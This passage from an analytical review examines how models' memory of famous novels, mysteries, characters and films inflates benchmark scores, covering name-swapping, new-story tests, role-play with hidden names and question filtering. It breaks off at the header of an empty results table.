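It would be easy to assume that a model knows a very famous novel in detail. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, describe a case where one didn't. They asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B how many people Dracula kills, directly or indirectly, on the voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they are. The model answered once from memory and once with the whole novel supplied:

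| Victims | Correct answer | From memory | With the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of the *Demeter* | 9 | 29 | 7 |
| Lucy Westenra | yes | yes | yes |
| Lucy's mother | yes | missing | yes |
| Renfield | yes | yes | "highly implied", not counted |
| Mr Swales | yes | missing | missing |
| Total | 13 | 31 | 9 |

(The researchers record the answer with the novel as 7, which is the model's figure for the crew alone.)

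The answer from memory mixes correct and invented details. It correctly describes the *Demeter* sailing from Varna to Whitby, the men vanishing one by one and the captain keeping a log. But it attributes the figure of 29 to a journal by Renfield that doesn't exist, and it attributes Renfield's death to "psychic draining", when in the novel Dracula breaks his back.

When given the text, the model made different mistakes. It correctly said that nine men set sail but counted only seven deaths, although it had correctly said from memory that the whole crew died. Either answer would have been right about the crew if the model had combined what it remembered with what it read.

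This result comes from one question put to one small model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every victim. The researchers also chose the question to showcase their own system, in which the same model took notes on each of the novel's letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, then revised each set of notes using the others. That system found all 13 victims, so the model could extract the information from the novel, and it failed with the plain text because it read it poorly.

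The example suggests that a novel's fame gives models detailed knowledge only of the parts that people write about. Many reviews and essays discuss what Dracula does to Lucy, but few give the size of the *Demeter*'s crew. The character portraits in the study guides, by contrast, cover exactly what people write about a famous novel. This may be why Llama 3 8B, a weaker model, did so well on them without being given any text.

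### What a passage can bring back

The answer from memory would count as wrong on a closed-book test, although the model had clearly learned a good deal about *Dracula*. Some of that learning could still help when the model has the text, because knowledge of the cast and the outline of the plot probably makes it easier to find the relevant passages in a long novel, even if the model never learned the detail in the question.

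A question also gives a model much less to work with than a passage does. The passage supplies names, phrases and the order of events, any of which might help the model recall something it learned. Cooper and colleagues found that longer prompts let Llama 3.1 70B reproduce far more of *Beloved* verbatim. Nobody has measured this for gist memory of characters in these studies, but a similar effect seems likely.

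The death of Mr Swales in Dracula shows how a model might recall a fact only when it reads the relevant scene. Swales is an old man in Whitby who is found dead on a churchyard seat with a broken neck and a look of horror on his face. The novel doesn't state outright that Dracula killed him, and Theologitis and colleagues cite CliffsNotes to support that conclusion. A model that had learned the same guide might omit Swales when asked to list victims without the novel, then recall the explanation when it reached the churchyard scene. A researcher comparing the two scores would then credit the correct answer to reading, because the closed-book test had shown no knowledge of his death. This didn't happen with Qwen3.5, which missed Swales both times.

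## Mysteries with swapped names and tests built on new stories

Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, gave three OpenAI models a collection of old mysteries and asked who did it, using the original names and several sets of replacements. The new names made very little difference to the scores. The models might not have been relying on memory, but they might also have recognised the plots despite the new names, or found the answer in the last few pages, since most detective writers name the culprit before the end.

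### Five sets of names

Gupta took the mysteries from Project Gutenberg. The published list has about 80 works, more than half by Arthur Conan Doyle, and includes *Crime and Punishment* and Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Gupta looked up most of the culprits in study guides such as CliffsNotes, and thought the models probably knew the culprits already from the stories and from notes and blog posts about them.

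Each story had five versions, the first of which kept the original names. In the second, Gupta swapped all the characters' names, apparently with one another. In the other three, the characters took the names of *Harry Potter* characters, Hollywood stars or Bollywood stars. Each model answered each question ten times, and Gupta scored its most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o mini 74.1%.

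Gupta shows the accuracy for each set of names only in a chart. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, put GPT-4o's accuracy at 84% and the drop after renaming at roughly 1% to 3%. With 80 stories, that drop means missing one or two more culprits, which could easily be chance.

Gupta also gives two conflicting accounts of which names lowered accuracy. According to the abstract, accuracy fell with some of the new names, "particularly those with wide recognition". According to the results section, accuracy was highest with the original names and dropped noticeably when the characters swapped names. It was higher with the famous names than with the swapped ones, and about the same across all three sets of famous names. Gupta suggests there that famous names help a model because they appear so often in its training data. The results section is more specific, so it is probably the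 better guide.

Memory could produce the same pattern. The culprit in Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity" is James Windibank, who poses as his stepdaughter's fiancé and then vanishes. If he is renamed Draco Malfoy, the name Windibank disappears from the text, and its absence can lead a model that remembers it to give a different answer. If he swaps names with an innocent character, the name Windibank stays in the text but belongs to the wrong person, so a model answering from memory gets the question wrong. Swapping names within a story is therefore a better test of memory, although it may also just confuse a model about who is who. Gupta doesn't report the wrong answers, which would help show whether memory is the cause, since a model relying on it would keep naming the original culprits.

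### The solution was in the text

The models Gupta tested were almost certainly given the solution along with the story. Gupta describes asking for the culprit after the model has read the story, and mentions no step that removes the ending. An appendix prints extracts from two of the stories under the heading "Point of Reveal", and in one of them Sherlock Holmes locks the door and tells Windibank that he has caught the man. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, also describe the stories as full texts.

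A model that had never encountered the story could therefore score well under any set of names by finding the passage where the detective explains everything. This may be why the *Harry Potter* names lowered scores so little here, when names borrowed from other series had badly misled GPT-4o about who was speaking in television scripts. A model that knew "A Case of Identity" could recognise it from the vanished bridegroom and his typewritten letters. Changing the names prevents neither, so scores should drop only slightly whether the models were reading, remembering or doing both. Leelawat and Griffin take even this small drop as a sign that GPT-4o had seen the stories in training, and they doubt that new names fully remove the advantage.

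GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell steeply as the stories got longer, while the two larger models' accuracy fell only slightly. The small model may have been searching the text for the solution and had more trouble finding it in a long novel. But nearly all the short works are Sherlock Holmes stories, so the longer works are less famous on average, and the small model may just have learned less about them in training.

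Gupta could have separated these explanations with two more tests, one closed-book and one with the text cut off just before the reveal. A model that failed the closed-book test but passed the other would probably have worked out the answer, or at least needed the scenes to recall it.

Models can also recognise novels after the names have been changed. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo extracts from ∞Bench, a benchmark whose creators replaced the main names in its novels. The model recognised the original novels and worked out which names had changed. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o about 100 multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench without any text from the novels. The model answered 77% correctly, against 25% by chance, which the earlier formula converts to a known share of 69%. If the questions kept the replacement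 names, the new names did very little to stop the model recognising the books.

### New questions about old novels

Yu and colleagues tried to make memory less useful by asking about events that don't appear in any novel. They had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent episodes from the earlier lives of 40 characters in 13 books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Rebecca* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Four annotators who knew the books well judged whether each of the 795 episodes was consistent with the novel or contradicted it, and a model taking the test has to make the same judgement.

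In one episode, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, enters the University of Bologna at 12 and deciphers an alchemist's manuscript. Dumas never describes Faria's education, but the episode suits the character, so the annotators marked it as consistent. In another, Faria goes to Goa and secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text. The annotators marked it as a contradiction because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel.

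No study guide discusses these episodes, and OpenAI's Deep Research, a service that searches the web and writes reports, judged only 63% of a sample of 100 correctly. But a model that remembers what Faria is like can still use that knowledge. Yu and colleagues tested models on the same sample without the book and with passages retrieved from it:

| Model | Without the book | With retrieved passages |
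|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.7% | 60.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.7% | 55.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Three people scored 82% on average, but they answered questions about books they already knew, so their scores also depended on familiarity.

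The passages raised the weaker models' scores by about five points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Yu and colleagues found that models with passages often became too critical and rejected harmless episodes over minor or debatable details. The passages totaled about 20,000 tokens per book, while the books averaged 408,000, and the researchers never supplied a whole novel. They also told the models in the prompt to combine the passages with what they already knew about the book, so the scores in the second column still partly reflect familiarity.

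The formula for known items would put Gemini 2.5 Pro's share at 37%, but it isn't reliable here because a model can reject some episodes just by knowing the genre, such as one in which a general in a mostly realistic historical novel learns magic from a hermit. Checking the models' reasoning by hand is more informative. Without the book, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer for a valid reason on 43% of the sample and DeepSeek-R1 on 47%. The three models that Yu and colleagues checked with passages scored 45% to 47%, and people scored 79%. Memory alone supported about as many well-reasoned answers as memory and passages together. Some of those reasons may have been easy to give, though, since a model can say that nothing in a novel rules out an episode even if it remembers the novel poorly.

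New questions seem to reduce the advantage of knowing the book. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o scored 56% on the prequels without the books, which is 19% of the way from guessing to human performance. It got 37% of the way on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, and 69% of the way on ∞Bench. The difference is probably partly due to the prequel questions being harder, because GPT-4o scored only 61% on them even with passages.

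### New novels

Karpinska and colleagues used mostly new books as well as new questions in their benchmark, NoCha. Of its 67 books, 63 are from 2023 and 2024 and four are classics. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The model receives the whole book and judges each claim separately. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing gives 25%.

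GPT-4o judged 55.8% of the pairs of claims correctly, Claude 3 Opus 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. No model with downloadable weights did better than guessing. New annotators who had read the same books checked a sample of individual claims and agreed with about 97% of the official answers.

Some of the mistakes concern character. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost of Clover plays music to cheer up her granddaughter and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. One of the true claims calls Clover benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the text "does not explicitly state that she is entirely benevolent". A reader infers her benevolence from what she does. If the novel were famous, a model could have picked up the word "benevolent" from a study guide instead.

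The four classics are *The Great Gatsby*, *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Karpinska and colleagues note that these were most likely in the training data, and they also report results without them. *Gatsby* was the only classic short enough for GPT-4o to process, and it accounts for 15 of the 617 pairs the model judged. Leaving the novel out would therefore change GPT-4o's score by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

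Yu and colleagues' results suggest a much larger gap between classic and recent books. They tested GPT-4o on the public part of NoCha, which covers the four classics, without giving it the books. It judged 80.2% of the single claims correctly, compared with 73.8% when it was given retrieved passages. Karpinska and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4o on the full benchmark, where nearly all the books are recent, and found that it judged about 77% of single claims correctly when given the whole book. GPT-4o thus did at least as well on classics from memory as on recent novels with the text.

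However, the claims about the classics may have been easier, and the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o. A direct comparison would also need GPT-4o's score on the recent novels without the text, which neither team reports. If that score were close to 50%, the 80.2% would be good evidence of familiarity with the classics. A score of 70% would mean that many of the claims were easy to guess.

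### Mysteries that nobody had put online

Leelawat and Griffin looked for stories that had never been online. They adapted 11 cases from *Watson & Holmes*, a tabletop detective game. The publisher sells the cases only in print, because players must not already know a case when they play it. The researchers therefore think the cases were unlikely to be in any model's training data. The publisher does offer a tutorial case free online.

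The player reads an introduction and then about 15 cards, each describing a place to visit, and answers the case questions again after every card. The official solution stays hidden throughout, unlike the solutions in Gupta's mysteries. GPT-4.1 marked the answers from 0 to 3. The overall score combines the final answers with the average along the way, so it rewards solving a case early:

| Player | Overall score | Final answers |
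|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.10 | 2.41 |
| Best of five students | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.45 | 1.86 |
| Average student | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.32 |

GPT-4o's final answers earned 44% of the available marks, whereas it named the culprit in more than 80% of Gupta's mysteries. The marking schemes differ too much for a direct comparison, but we would expect such a gap if familiar plots and printed solutions had helped GPT-4o with Gupta's mysteries.

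Asking the questions repeatedly also partly checks for familiarity. GPT-5's score kept rising as it read more cards, which a model that had learned the solutions would hardly have needed. It was already ahead of the average student after reading only the introduction, which might look suspicious, but Leelawat and Griffin attribute this early lead to bold guesses from several slight hints.

Zou and Xu went further and used original mysteries written in Chinese for their test. The models read a story of 120 or 134 numbered sentences, choose the sentences that are clues and name everyone involved in the killing. Zou and Xu released the first story as an online game on 14 August 2026 and tested the models the same day. They began testing models on the second story after it had been online for nine days. They say they cannot rule out earlier exposure, but they turned off web search, and nine days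 is very little time for a story to get into a model's training data.

The six models, which were from 2026 and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did badly. On the first story, their average scores ranged from 9.4 to 15.0 out of 53. On the second, 28 of the 37 usable runs ended with a negative score, because the test deducted points for wrong accusations. In 31 of the 37, the model accused the same three people, all innocent according to the official answer.

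These low scores should not be attributed to the loss of familiarity. The second story also retells the death from the first, and the prompt asks who took part in the homicide without specifying which death. Two of the three supposedly innocent people are official culprits in the first story, so the models may have been answering about that death instead. The first story's official culprits also include the narrator, who contributed to the death unknowingly, and no model named the narrator in any of 30 runs. Thousands of people have played the games, but Zou and Xu haven't yet published the players' scores. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether the models reasoned badly or the official answers were unreasonable.

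### How long a story stays new

Karpinska and colleagues consider newly published fiction the safest test material, but they acknowledge that a benchmark built on it needs constant updating. That takes money and time. The claims for the 67 books cost $3,330, running the commercial models cost about $8,000, and two of the researchers each spent around 160 hours working with the annotators. They keep the claims about copyrighted books private, which protects the questions and answers but doesn't stop reviewers, students and fans from discussing the books online. Some of the novels from early 2023 may have had plenty of reviews by the time developers collected the training data for the 2024 models.

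New novels can reuse familiar characters. *Long Island*, one of the 2024 novels in NoCha, is Colm Tóibín's sequel to his 2009 novel *Brooklyn*, which later became a film. A model with *Brooklyn* in its training data already has a good deal of information about the heroine. The *Watson & Holmes* cases also feature a famous character, Sherlock Holmes, although knowing about him is unlikely to help much in working out who poisoned a particular victim.

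New books may also be harder or easier than famous ones for reasons unrelated to memory. In NoCha, the six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, where the author invents much of the world. Replacing classics with recent fantasy novels would therefore probably lower a model's score even if the model had no memory of the classics. Familiarity may still account for some of the historical group's lead, because that group presumably includes the four classics, which are all set before the Second World War. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to match old and new books by genre and length, and check that people found the questions about both equally hard.

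Yu and colleagues argue that newer models inevitably become familiar with NoCha's recent novels as training data grow. This is very plausible, but the high scores they cite come from the public part of the benchmark, which contains only classics. Researchers could test this directly by giving each new model the claims about the 2023 and 2024 novels without the books. Each pair has one true and one false claim, so a model that knew nothing about a novel should judge both correctly in about a quarter of the pairs, or slightly more if some false claims are implausible. If later models did steadily better on the same claims, the most likely reason would be that they had learned about the novels.

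## Playing famous characters with their names hidden

In a role-play test, a model answers as a character instead of answering questions about one. The tester supplies a profile of the character's history, personality and relationships, often with some earlier dialogue, and then someone speaks to the character. For the ferry story, the profile might describe Marta as a ferry owner who forgets to charge her neighbours, and Ilse might ask her where the four crowns went. A good reply is one Marta would plausibly give.

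A famous character's name can give a model far more information than the profile does. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much this matters by hiding the name. In an example on their conference poster, a model is told to act as Harry Potter and answer a question. It replies that this "sounds like something Professor Flitwick would spring on us". The instruction doesn't mention Flitwick, a teacher at Harry's school, but the name "Harry Potter" is enough for the model to bring him up.

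That is welcome in a Harry Potter chatbot. Peng and Chen are more interested in whether role-play scores predict how well a model would impersonate someone it has never encountered, such as a private individual. The model would then have to rely entirely on the profile, because it would know nothing about the name.

### How the two benchmarks work

Peng and Chen replaced the name of the character being played with the placeholder "anonymous character". A profile of Harry, for example, would begin by calling the anonymous character an orphaned boy. After the model replied, they put the real name back so that the placeholder would not affect the marking. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B on two existing benchmarks.

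CharacterEval is a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters and 8,032 questions. The model reads a profile and the conversation so far, then writes the character's next reply. A reward model trained by the benchmark's creators scores each reply from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. Peng and Chen focus on the five that make up "character consistency". Three of these measure how much of the character's knowledge the reply shows, whether that knowledge is accurate, and whether the model has made things up. The other two measure how well the character's behaviour and way of speaking fit the profile. CharacterEval is still in use, for example in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026).

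*RoleAgent* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other benchmark, RoleAgentBench, which covers 128 characters from 25 English and Chinese scripts. GPT-4 helped write the questions and reference answers, and human annotators revised them. Peng and Chen used the 54 characters in the public part and two of the four tasks, replying to another character and summarising. GPT-4o-mini compared the reply written with the character's name shown against the one written with it hidden, then compared them again in the opposite order. A reply won only if GPT-4o-mini chose it both times, and the result was a tie if the two choices differed.

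### A small and uneven effect

These are the average character-consistency scores on CharacterEval:

| Model | Name shown | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.250 | 3.229 | −0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Only GPT-4o's fall is statistically significant. (The paper's main table gives Gemini's first score as 3.329, apparently through a copying error. One of the five scores behind that average is identical to Gemini's score for human-likeness, a different quality, and the figure in the appendix brings the average down to 3.250.)

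For RoleAgentBench, Peng and Chen show the win rates only in a chart, but they report that the replies written with the name consistently won more often. Win rates don't measure how much better the winning replies were, since a judge can regularly prefer one of two nearly equal replies.

Peng and Chen's conclusion that hiding names "significantly degrades role-playing performance" is too strong for the CharacterEval results. GPT-4o's score fell by about 2% of the four-point range, the other two models' scores hardly changed, and the ranking of the three models stayed the same. Renaming has lowered scores more in some reading tests, including *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), where four models lost 3.5 to 9.7 points.

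Still, the effect is probably real. Across the 12 qualities and three models, 31 of the 36 scores were lower with the name hidden. The scores aren't independent, because the reward model graded the same replies on every quality, but such a lopsided split would be surprising if names made no difference.

The choice of tasks may also have kept the effect small on RoleAgentBench. Liu and colleagues had already run something like a closed-book test there. They gave GPT-3.5 the questions without any information from the scripts, and compared two famous titles, *Harry Potter* and *Friends*, with two less common ones, *Alias* and *Degrassi: The Next Generation*:

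| Task | Famous | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge (accuracy) | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| Reaction (accuracy) | 57.6% | 24.3% |
| Replying to another character (win rate) | 29.4% | 26.7% |
| Summarising (win rate) | 20.5% | 31.9% |

The self-knowledge task has true-or-false questions about the character's job, name, relationships and personality, so a score of 55% is barely better than guessing. The reaction task tests whether the character responds differently to different people. GPT-3.5 scored much higher on these two tasks when the title was famous, but its scores on the other two were similar or lower. Peng and Chen left out self-knowledge and reaction because they considered them less relevant to role-playing ability. Each group has only two titles, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that familiarity helps least on the tasks they kept.

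### What GPT-4o lost

When the character's name was hidden, GPT-4o's behaviour score dropped from 2.839 to 2.607, which accounted for half of its total loss on character consistency. Its three knowledge scores fell by only about 0.05 each, though they should fall the most if the name helps by reminding a model of facts about the character.

A sample reply from the paper may explain why. When the model plays Draco Malfoy under his own name, it begins with the stage direction "(Scoffs)" and then insults Neville Longbottom. The anonymous version is just as rude but has no stage direction. A famous name may prompt a model to add more gestures and attitude, and the reward model may score that higher. This would be a real but rather superficial effect of familiarity.

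GPT-4o also lost an average of 0.06 points for conversational ability and 0.08 for the group of qualities that includes empathy and varied expression. These losses are nearly as large as the 0.09 for character consistency, even though fluency and coherence depend little on knowledge of a character such as Malfoy.

### Leaks and awkward placeholders

Hiding a character's name often doesn't hide who the character is. A profile of Harry still mentions Ron and Hermione, and Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may identify a character from the people around them, nicknames or well-known traits. In the Malfoy example, Professor McGonagall asks about the flying lesson in which he provoked Potter, who was then discovered as a possible Quidditch player for Gryffindor. Anyone who has read the book knows she is talking to Malfoy. The anonymous reply also mentions Longbottom's Remembrall, a magical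 glass ball that isn't in the question, though it may have been in the profile or the earlier dialogue.

Peng and Chen don't report asking the models who the anonymous character was. Jiang and Ferraro found that GPT-4o could name the source of 56% of passages with the names masked, so it probably recognised many of these characters too. If so, the experiment compared naming a character with strongly hinting at who it was, and it understates how much familiarity contributes to the original scores.

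The placeholder could also bias the result the other way. People don't address each other as "anonymous character", and a model may write stiffer replies to dialogue that reads so oddly. GPT-4o's losses on general conversational qualities are consistent with this, although a model that knows a character well might also converse more naturally. Giving Malfoy an ordinary invented name would have avoided the problem. Testing invented characters with and without the placeholder would have shown how large the effect was, because a model can't have learned about them in training, so any fall in scores would have to come from the placeholder.

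### Judges who know the character

A judge model that has learned about Malfoy in training can recognise details that aren't in the profile. Peng and Chen restored the names before marking, and their instructions gave GPT-4o-mini the character's name along with the profile and a reference answer. The instructions also told it to prefer the reply with more "knowledge and memories related to the role; the richer, the better". When a question came with a reference answer, GPT-4o-mini was supposed to use it as the standard for what the character knows, but it probably couldn't exclude everything else it had learned about *Harry Potter*.

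These instructions reward a model for using what it remembers. If the named Malfoy mentions a true detail from the novels and the anonymous one sticks to the profile, the named one should win, even though both followed the profile equally well. The higher win rates for named replies therefore partly reflect how Peng and Chen defined good role-play. Testing how well a model can work from a profile alone would require a judge that also relies only on the profile, ideally with the name still hidden.

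Human judges can have the same problem. In a later experiment, Peng and Chen asked two psychology graduate students to compare replies, and chose *Harry Potter* characters because the students knew the series well. This knowledge made them better at spotting an unconvincing portrayal of Malfoy, but also likely to reward details from outside the profile. The students' agreement was only fair to moderate.

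### Adding a personality type

That later experiment tested whether describing the character's personality would improve the anonymous replies. Peng and Chen added a four-letter Myers-Briggs type, such as INTJ, and an explanation of its letters. They obtained the types in three ways. In the first, the model filled in a 60-item questionnaire in character. In the second, it answered open-ended questions and Gemini inferred the type. In the third, they used votes from visitors to the Personality Database, a website where people classify fictional characters.

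These are the character-consistency scores for the 43 CharacterEval characters listed on that website, all with their names hidden:

| Model | No type | Questionnaire | Interview | Website votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.801 | 2.975 | 2.960 | 2.875 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.254 | 3.282 | 3.262 | 3.289 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.898 | 2.887 | 2.884 | 2.887 |

GPT-4o improved by up to 0.17 points, nearly twice its drop when the characters' names were hidden, although that drop was measured on all 77 characters. Gemini improved slightly and Llama got slightly worse. On RoleAgentBench, replies with personality information won more often than they lost in 29 of 36 combinations of model, task and type of personality information, often by a small margin, according to the figures on Peng and Chen's poster.

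GPT-4o's improvement is hard to explain by added knowledge of the character. In the questionnaire version, it worked out the personality type from the anonymous profile it already had, so it gained no new information. The website votes did add information, from people who knew the character by name, but they helped GPT-4o less. With the questionnaire, its behaviour score rose from 2.541 to 3.337 and its score for varied expression from 2.020 to 2.938, while its accuracy about the character's knowledge fell slightly. The personality type probably led GPT-4o to act more expressively, much as a famous name seems to.

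Peng and Chen ran the personality experiments only with hidden names. The same addition might have helped just as much with the names visible. If so, the improvement would be weak evidence of how to make up for lost familiarity.

### Famous and invented characters in the same format

In *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 famous characters from 34 well-known works with 102 invented ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise fan-wiki pages about the famous characters into profiles with 38 fields, such as goals, moral principles and friendly relationships. For the invented characters, GPT-oss-120B wrote new stories, which Claude summarised in the same format.

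The models then took two tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. In PersonaGym, a character answers a single question and receives a score from 1 to 5. In CoSER, three characters improvise a scene of 18 turns, and the judge deducts points for flaws. The January 2026 version of the study reports these averages:

| Model | PersonaGym, famous | PersonaGym, invented | CoSER, famous | CoSER, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
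| Qwen3 8B | 4.55 | 4.43 | 37.33 | 38.12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.63 | 4.45 | 39.11 | 39.91 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 4.55 | 4.48 | 13.99 | 23.45 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 4.52 | 4.47 | 34.65 | 37.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.59 | 4.54 | 51.20 | 51.27 |

On single questions, models scored 0.05 to 0.18 points higher when playing famous characters than when playing invented ones, and all five differences were statistically significant. In the longer scenes, they scored at least as high with the invented characters, but that advantage was significant only for the two GPT-oss models. One of those two had written the invented characters' stories, which may have made the characters easier for both to play.

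Jun and colleagues later revised the study as *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, replacing the GPT-oss models with Mistral Small and Olmo 3.1 32B. The lead for famous characters on PersonaGym shrank to at most 0.07 points, and DeepSeek scored very slightly higher with invented characters. On CoSER, all five models now scored higher with invented characters, by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Human raters also saw little difference. On PersonaGym, they gave Qwen3 8B 4.29 for famous characters and 4.25 for invented ones.

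Even the small lead on PersonaGym may not come from familiarity. In the January version, 56% of the famous characters were morally positive, compared with 44% of the invented ones. In the revised study, models scored 0.20 to 0.36 points higher when they played moral characters. If those figures apply to both versions, the larger share of moral characters alone would put the famous group ahead by 0.02 to 0.04 points.

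The reason fame doesn't help in longer scenes is less clear. Jun and colleagues found that famous characters lost ground as scenes grew from 6 to 24 turns. The January version of their paper suggests that models come to rely on the conversation instead of prior knowledge, whereas the revision suggests that this knowledge starts to interfere. The judge, GPT-4o, could also be responsible. It has learned how Sherlock Holmes is supposed to behave, so it may detect flaws in his dialogue that it would miss in an invented detective's.

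The revised study also includes a check close to the control that Peng and Chen's experiment lacks. Jun and colleagues paired each famous character with the most similar invented one and swapped their names, ages, genders, origins and appearances, leaving the rest of each profile unchanged. On PersonaGym, the two models they tested lost 0.16 and 0.17 points on the famous characters and 0.11 and 0.18 on the invented ones. Since the invented characters weren't famous to begin with, most of the loss probably came from swapped details that didn't fit the rest of the profile. A similar loss from the placeholder could account for much of GPT-4o's 0.09-point fall on CharacterEval.

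## Questions about Hollywood films answered from the title

A model can answer some questions about a film from its title, even though a title gives it much less information than a character profile does. Bamman and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 61 old Hollywood films. They then removed the questions that three leading models had answered from the title and year, and tested other models on the rest. Their study therefore measures familiarity and shows how hard it is to filter out.

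### The films and the questions

The films date from 1929 to 1963 and include *His Girl Friday*, *A Star Is Born* and *All Quiet on the Western Front*. Copyright usually prevents researchers from sharing the films they use in a benchmark, so Bamman and colleagues searched copyright records for films that are probably in the public domain in the United States. They wanted popular films, so they kept only those among the 100 highest earners of their year, according to the trade magazine *Variety*. Some of these hits, such as *Weary River*, are probably obscure today.

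Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote 779 questions with four options each. The questions fall into eight categories, ranging from plot and character to the symbolism of objects. One plot question is why Charles, the murderer in *The Stranger*, doesn't leave the scene of the crime right away, and one character question is which character is shown smoking.

To measure human performance, the researchers gave 133 questions about ten of the films to colleagues on the project who hadn't written the questions. The colleagues watched each film, could return to it while answering, and got 82.0% right. Some of their mistakes came from ambiguous options and others from scenes that are easy to miss.

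### What three models knew from the title

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each question with only the film's title and year, and told them to answer from their knowledge of the film. Corrected for guessing, their scores of 39% to 41% imply that they knew about a fifth of the answers. Gemini, for example, answered 307 questions correctly, but would have known only about 150 of those answers and guessed the rest.

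The models may have answered some questions correctly by choosing the most plausible option rather than by drawing on familiarity with the films, even though the question writers avoided obviously irrelevant options. Asking the same three models the same questions without the title would have shown how much plausibility contributed, although some questions would still identify the film. For example, a question about Hildy going to talk to Earl Williams can only be about *His Girl Friday* or another version of the same play.

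### How the filter works

Bamman and colleagues ranked the questions by how many of the three models had answered them correctly from the title and year. They added questions to the benchmark in that order, starting with those no model got right, and stopped when the models' average score on the chosen questions reached 25%, the score expected from guessing. This left 628 questions and excluded 151.

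The published figures imply that all three models answered all 151 excluded questions correctly. Together, the models gave about 926 correct answers to the full set. Subtracting three for each excluded question leaves 473 correct answers out of 1,884, or 25.1%.

The excluded questions make up 19.4% of the original set, almost exactly the average share that the correction for guessing counts as known. Removing correctly answered questions until the score drops to chance always removes the share that the correction counts as known, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

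The filter removes questions that all three models know the answer to, but it misses most of those that only one model knows. If only Gemini knows an answer, the question is removed only when the other two models both guess correctly, which happens one time in 16, so about 94% of such questions would stay in the benchmark. Du and colleagues used a much stricter rule for their questions about novels, deleting any question that even one model answered correctly. That works when models have to write their own answers, because lucky guesses are rare. With four options and three models, it would delete 58% of the questions even if no model knew any of the answers.

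The 25% average on the remaining questions is also a product of how they were selected. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so choosing questions partly because models missed them favours ones they happened to miss. If the same three models answered the 628 questions again, they would probably score somewhat higher, just as Du and colleagues' filtering models later correctly answered some questions that they had all failed.

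### Which questions the filter removed

The share of questions removed varied a good deal by category:

| Category | What the questions ask about | Original questions | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Gender roles and social identity | 36 | 39% |
| Symbolism | What recurring objects, sounds or actions mean | 29 | 24% |
| Temporality | The order of events | 68 | 22% |
| Plot | The purpose of scenes, and characters' goals | 196 | 21% |
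| Object identification | Objects on screen and their uses | 115 | 20% |
| Character | Roles, behaviour, dress and relationships | 162 | 17% |
| Perspective | Who knows what, and when | 58 | 16% |
| Setting | Places, and where characters stand in them | 115 | 13% |

Bamman and colleagues suggest that models have learned more about common topics of film analysis, such as representation and symbolism, than about specific visual details. That fits the earlier results for novels. But the figure for representation comes from only 14 removed questions, and some of those may have been easy to guess. For example, a model could answer some of them from how Hollywood usually portrayed women in the 1930s, without any information about the particular film.

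The character category covers visible details such as who smokes, while questions about motives, such as why Charles stays at the scene of the murder, can count as plot. The 17% for character therefore should not be taken as the share of character-understanding questions in general that can be answered from the title. The difference between the removal rates for character and plot is also small enough to be chance.

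Filtering hardly changes the balance between categories. Representation falls from 4.6% of the questions to 3.5%, and character rises from 20.8% to 21.5%. The change within each category probably matters more, because the filter tends to remove questions about what people discuss most. Reviews often focus on what a character wants and why. A question about this may be a good test of whether a model can follow a film, but the filter will remove it if all three models have learned the answer from reviews.

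### Scores with the film supplied

Bamman and colleagues tested a different and mostly smaller group of models on the 628 remaining questions. They supplied the film in several forms, including automatically transcribed subtitles, 256 still frames, and captions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for clips of about a minute with sound. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to process the full video with its soundtrack. These are the percentages of correct answers:

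| Model | Question only | Subtitles | Still frames | Clip captions | Full video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
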